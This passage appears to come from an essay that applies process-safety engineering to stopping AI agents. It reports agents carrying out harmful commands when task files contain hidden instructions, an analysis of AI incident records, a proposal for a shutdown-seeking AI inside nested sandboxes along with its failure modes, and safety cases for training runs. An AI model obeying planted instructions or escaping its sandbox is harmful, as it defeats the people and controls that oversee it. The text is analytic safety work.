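The demand rate isn't fixed either. At one setting, the largest of the three language models caused harm in 31 of the 39 tasks where a file contained the hidden instruction, and in none of the tasks without it. The share of tasks ending in harm would therefore be about 0.8% if attackers tampered with 1% of tasks, and about 79% if they tampered with all of them. Engineers can use past records to estimate how often a process plant's equipment will fail, but attackers can change how often they tamper with tasks at any time.

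The faults are also systematic. At one setting, the smallest model issued the same forbidden command first every time. Unlike a pressure vessel, a sufficiently capable agent may also act on the equipment meant to stop it.

A SIL makes more sense for the conventional program that revokes an agent's permissions. After 3,000 independent tests without a failure, the company could claim with 95% confidence that the program's failure rate is low enough for SIL 3. The software would still have to meet the development requirements for that level. That failure rate also wouldn't cover how reliably the company detects the danger, or whether the agent's work is in a safe state afterwards.

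### What was missing in 1,213 incidents

Incident records could in principle show how often real AI systems are stopped. Perez used the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported harms and near misses. He set aside 80 incidents to develop his coding rules and excluded another 187 in which AI was incidental to the harm, which left 1,213.

In 972 of these, or about 80%, nothing stopped the system while it was doing harm. Withdrawing a product after the harm was complete didn't count as stopping it. Of the 241 systems that did stop, only 32 had a technical cutoff that acted in real time. Companies, government agencies, courts and infrastructure providers stopped the rest.

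Perez judged that a stop was feasible in 632 incidents but that either the technology or the legal authority for it was missing. Legal authority was missing in 506 of them, but technology was more often missing in incidents involving physical harm (51 of 64) and in those involving systems that acted with little supervision (30 of 35).

We can infer little about software agents from that last figure, because only six of the 30 incidents involved them, while 15 involved vehicles and eight involved robots. The figure for physical harm also includes 18 chatbots and similar systems that never moved anything, mostly in cases of self-harm or bad medical advice.

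Perez had two language models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, code the incidents independently under rules he had written in advance. The models agreed in 80% of cases on what stopped the system, but his statistics imply that they would have agreed in about 63% by chance, because most incidents had no stop. They agreed in 60% of cases on whether a stop was feasible, compared with about 41% by chance. There is no agreement figure for the distinction between missing technology and missing authority.

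Perez settled the disagreements about physical harm and autonomous systems. He also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which the models had agreed, and changed the coding of five. Two models can make the same mistake, just as two networks trained on the same images can, so their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between independent coders would be.

A system that somebody stopped before it did any harm is less likely to appear in the database, and nobody knows how many such cases there were. An engineer therefore couldn't use the 80% as a probability of failure on demand for stopping AI.

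### An AI with the goal of being switched off

Most proposals for stopping an agent put the controls outside it. *Shutdown Safety Valves for Advanced AI* (Conitzer, 2026) instead suggests giving an advanced AI the primary goal of being switched off, so that it has no reason to prevent its own shutdown. Its secondary goal would be to do useful work when it can't get itself switched off.

The AI would run inside two nested sandboxes (isolated computing environments) with an off switch between them. The inner sandbox is deliberately weak, and the outer one is as strong as possible. An ordinary AI can't get out of the inner sandbox, so it does the work. One with dangerous abilities gets out easily and switches itself off, much as a relief valve opens when the pressure is too high. For example, developers worried about an AI gaining unrestricted access to the web could set up a web page that switches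 it off as soon as it visits.

Conitzer shows that the scheme would prevent dangerous AI under four conditions:

- Every dangerous set of abilities is preceded by a lesser set that is enough to escape the inner sandbox.
- Developers fully test an AI that falls between those two points before they try anything stronger.
- That AI really does switch itself off at once.
- Developers then stop building stronger ones.

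The second condition rules out large jumps in ability. Suppose an AI can escape the inner sandbox at an ability of 80 and becomes dangerous at 100. If developers go from 70 to 95, the new AI switches itself off, which warns them. If they go from 70 to 105, the first AI able to escape is already dangerous.

Conitzer calls these assumptions strong and lists ways the scheme could fail. Developers might respond to each shutdown by strengthening the inner sandbox until it no longer gives any warning. People could come to depend on an AI that later finds a way to switch itself off. The AI might also change things in the outside world first to make sure its shutdown succeeds. Today's language models don't simply pursue whatever goal a prompt gives them, so the scheme may not work as written on current systems. Conitzer presents it as an addition to other safety methods.

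For a safety engineer, the main problem is that the shutdown is not independent of the AI. The spring on the vessel's inlet valve works even if the control system fails completely. Here the AI shuts itself down, so the protection works only if the AI pursues its goals as intended, and a fault in those goals could disable the protection. The shutdown is also difficult to test. Developers could make the inner sandbox easier to escape and check that a weaker AI switches itself off, but a stronger AI might behave differently.

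### Safety cases for training runs

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before training runs continue. A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use. The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) had already criticised how AI researchers were adapting the safety case. It argues that most safety cases for advanced AI concentrate on whether to release a finished model, and rest on tests that found no dangerous behaviour. Aircraft makers also test their engines, but their main argument for safety is that engineers made careful decisions throughout the design. The paper calls for a safety case that begins before training, covers choices such as which data to use, and continues until the model is retired.

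Requiring a safety case before training continues would meet part of this criticism, because developers could still change the design. It would help less if they treated the safety case as one more document to approve, which safety engineers call "paper safety". Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead of writing safety cases. Feakins and colleagues reply that the purpose of a safety case is to collect evidence about risks throughout development. They base their argument on other industries and don't test whether safety cases would make AI development safer.

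A training run can be easier to stop than an agent at work. Developers can save the model's weights and turn off the computers, and the saved weights do nothing until somebody loads them. This is close to a fail-passive state, provided nobody has copied the weights elsewhere. But if the training lets the model use real tools, stopping the run can leave the same unfinished work as stopping any other agent.

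The safety case would also have to specify what triggers a stop and who may restart the run. If developers test for a dangerous ability every two weeks, the model could have that ability for almost two weeks before anybody knows. Until the next test, safety depends on limiting what the model can access.
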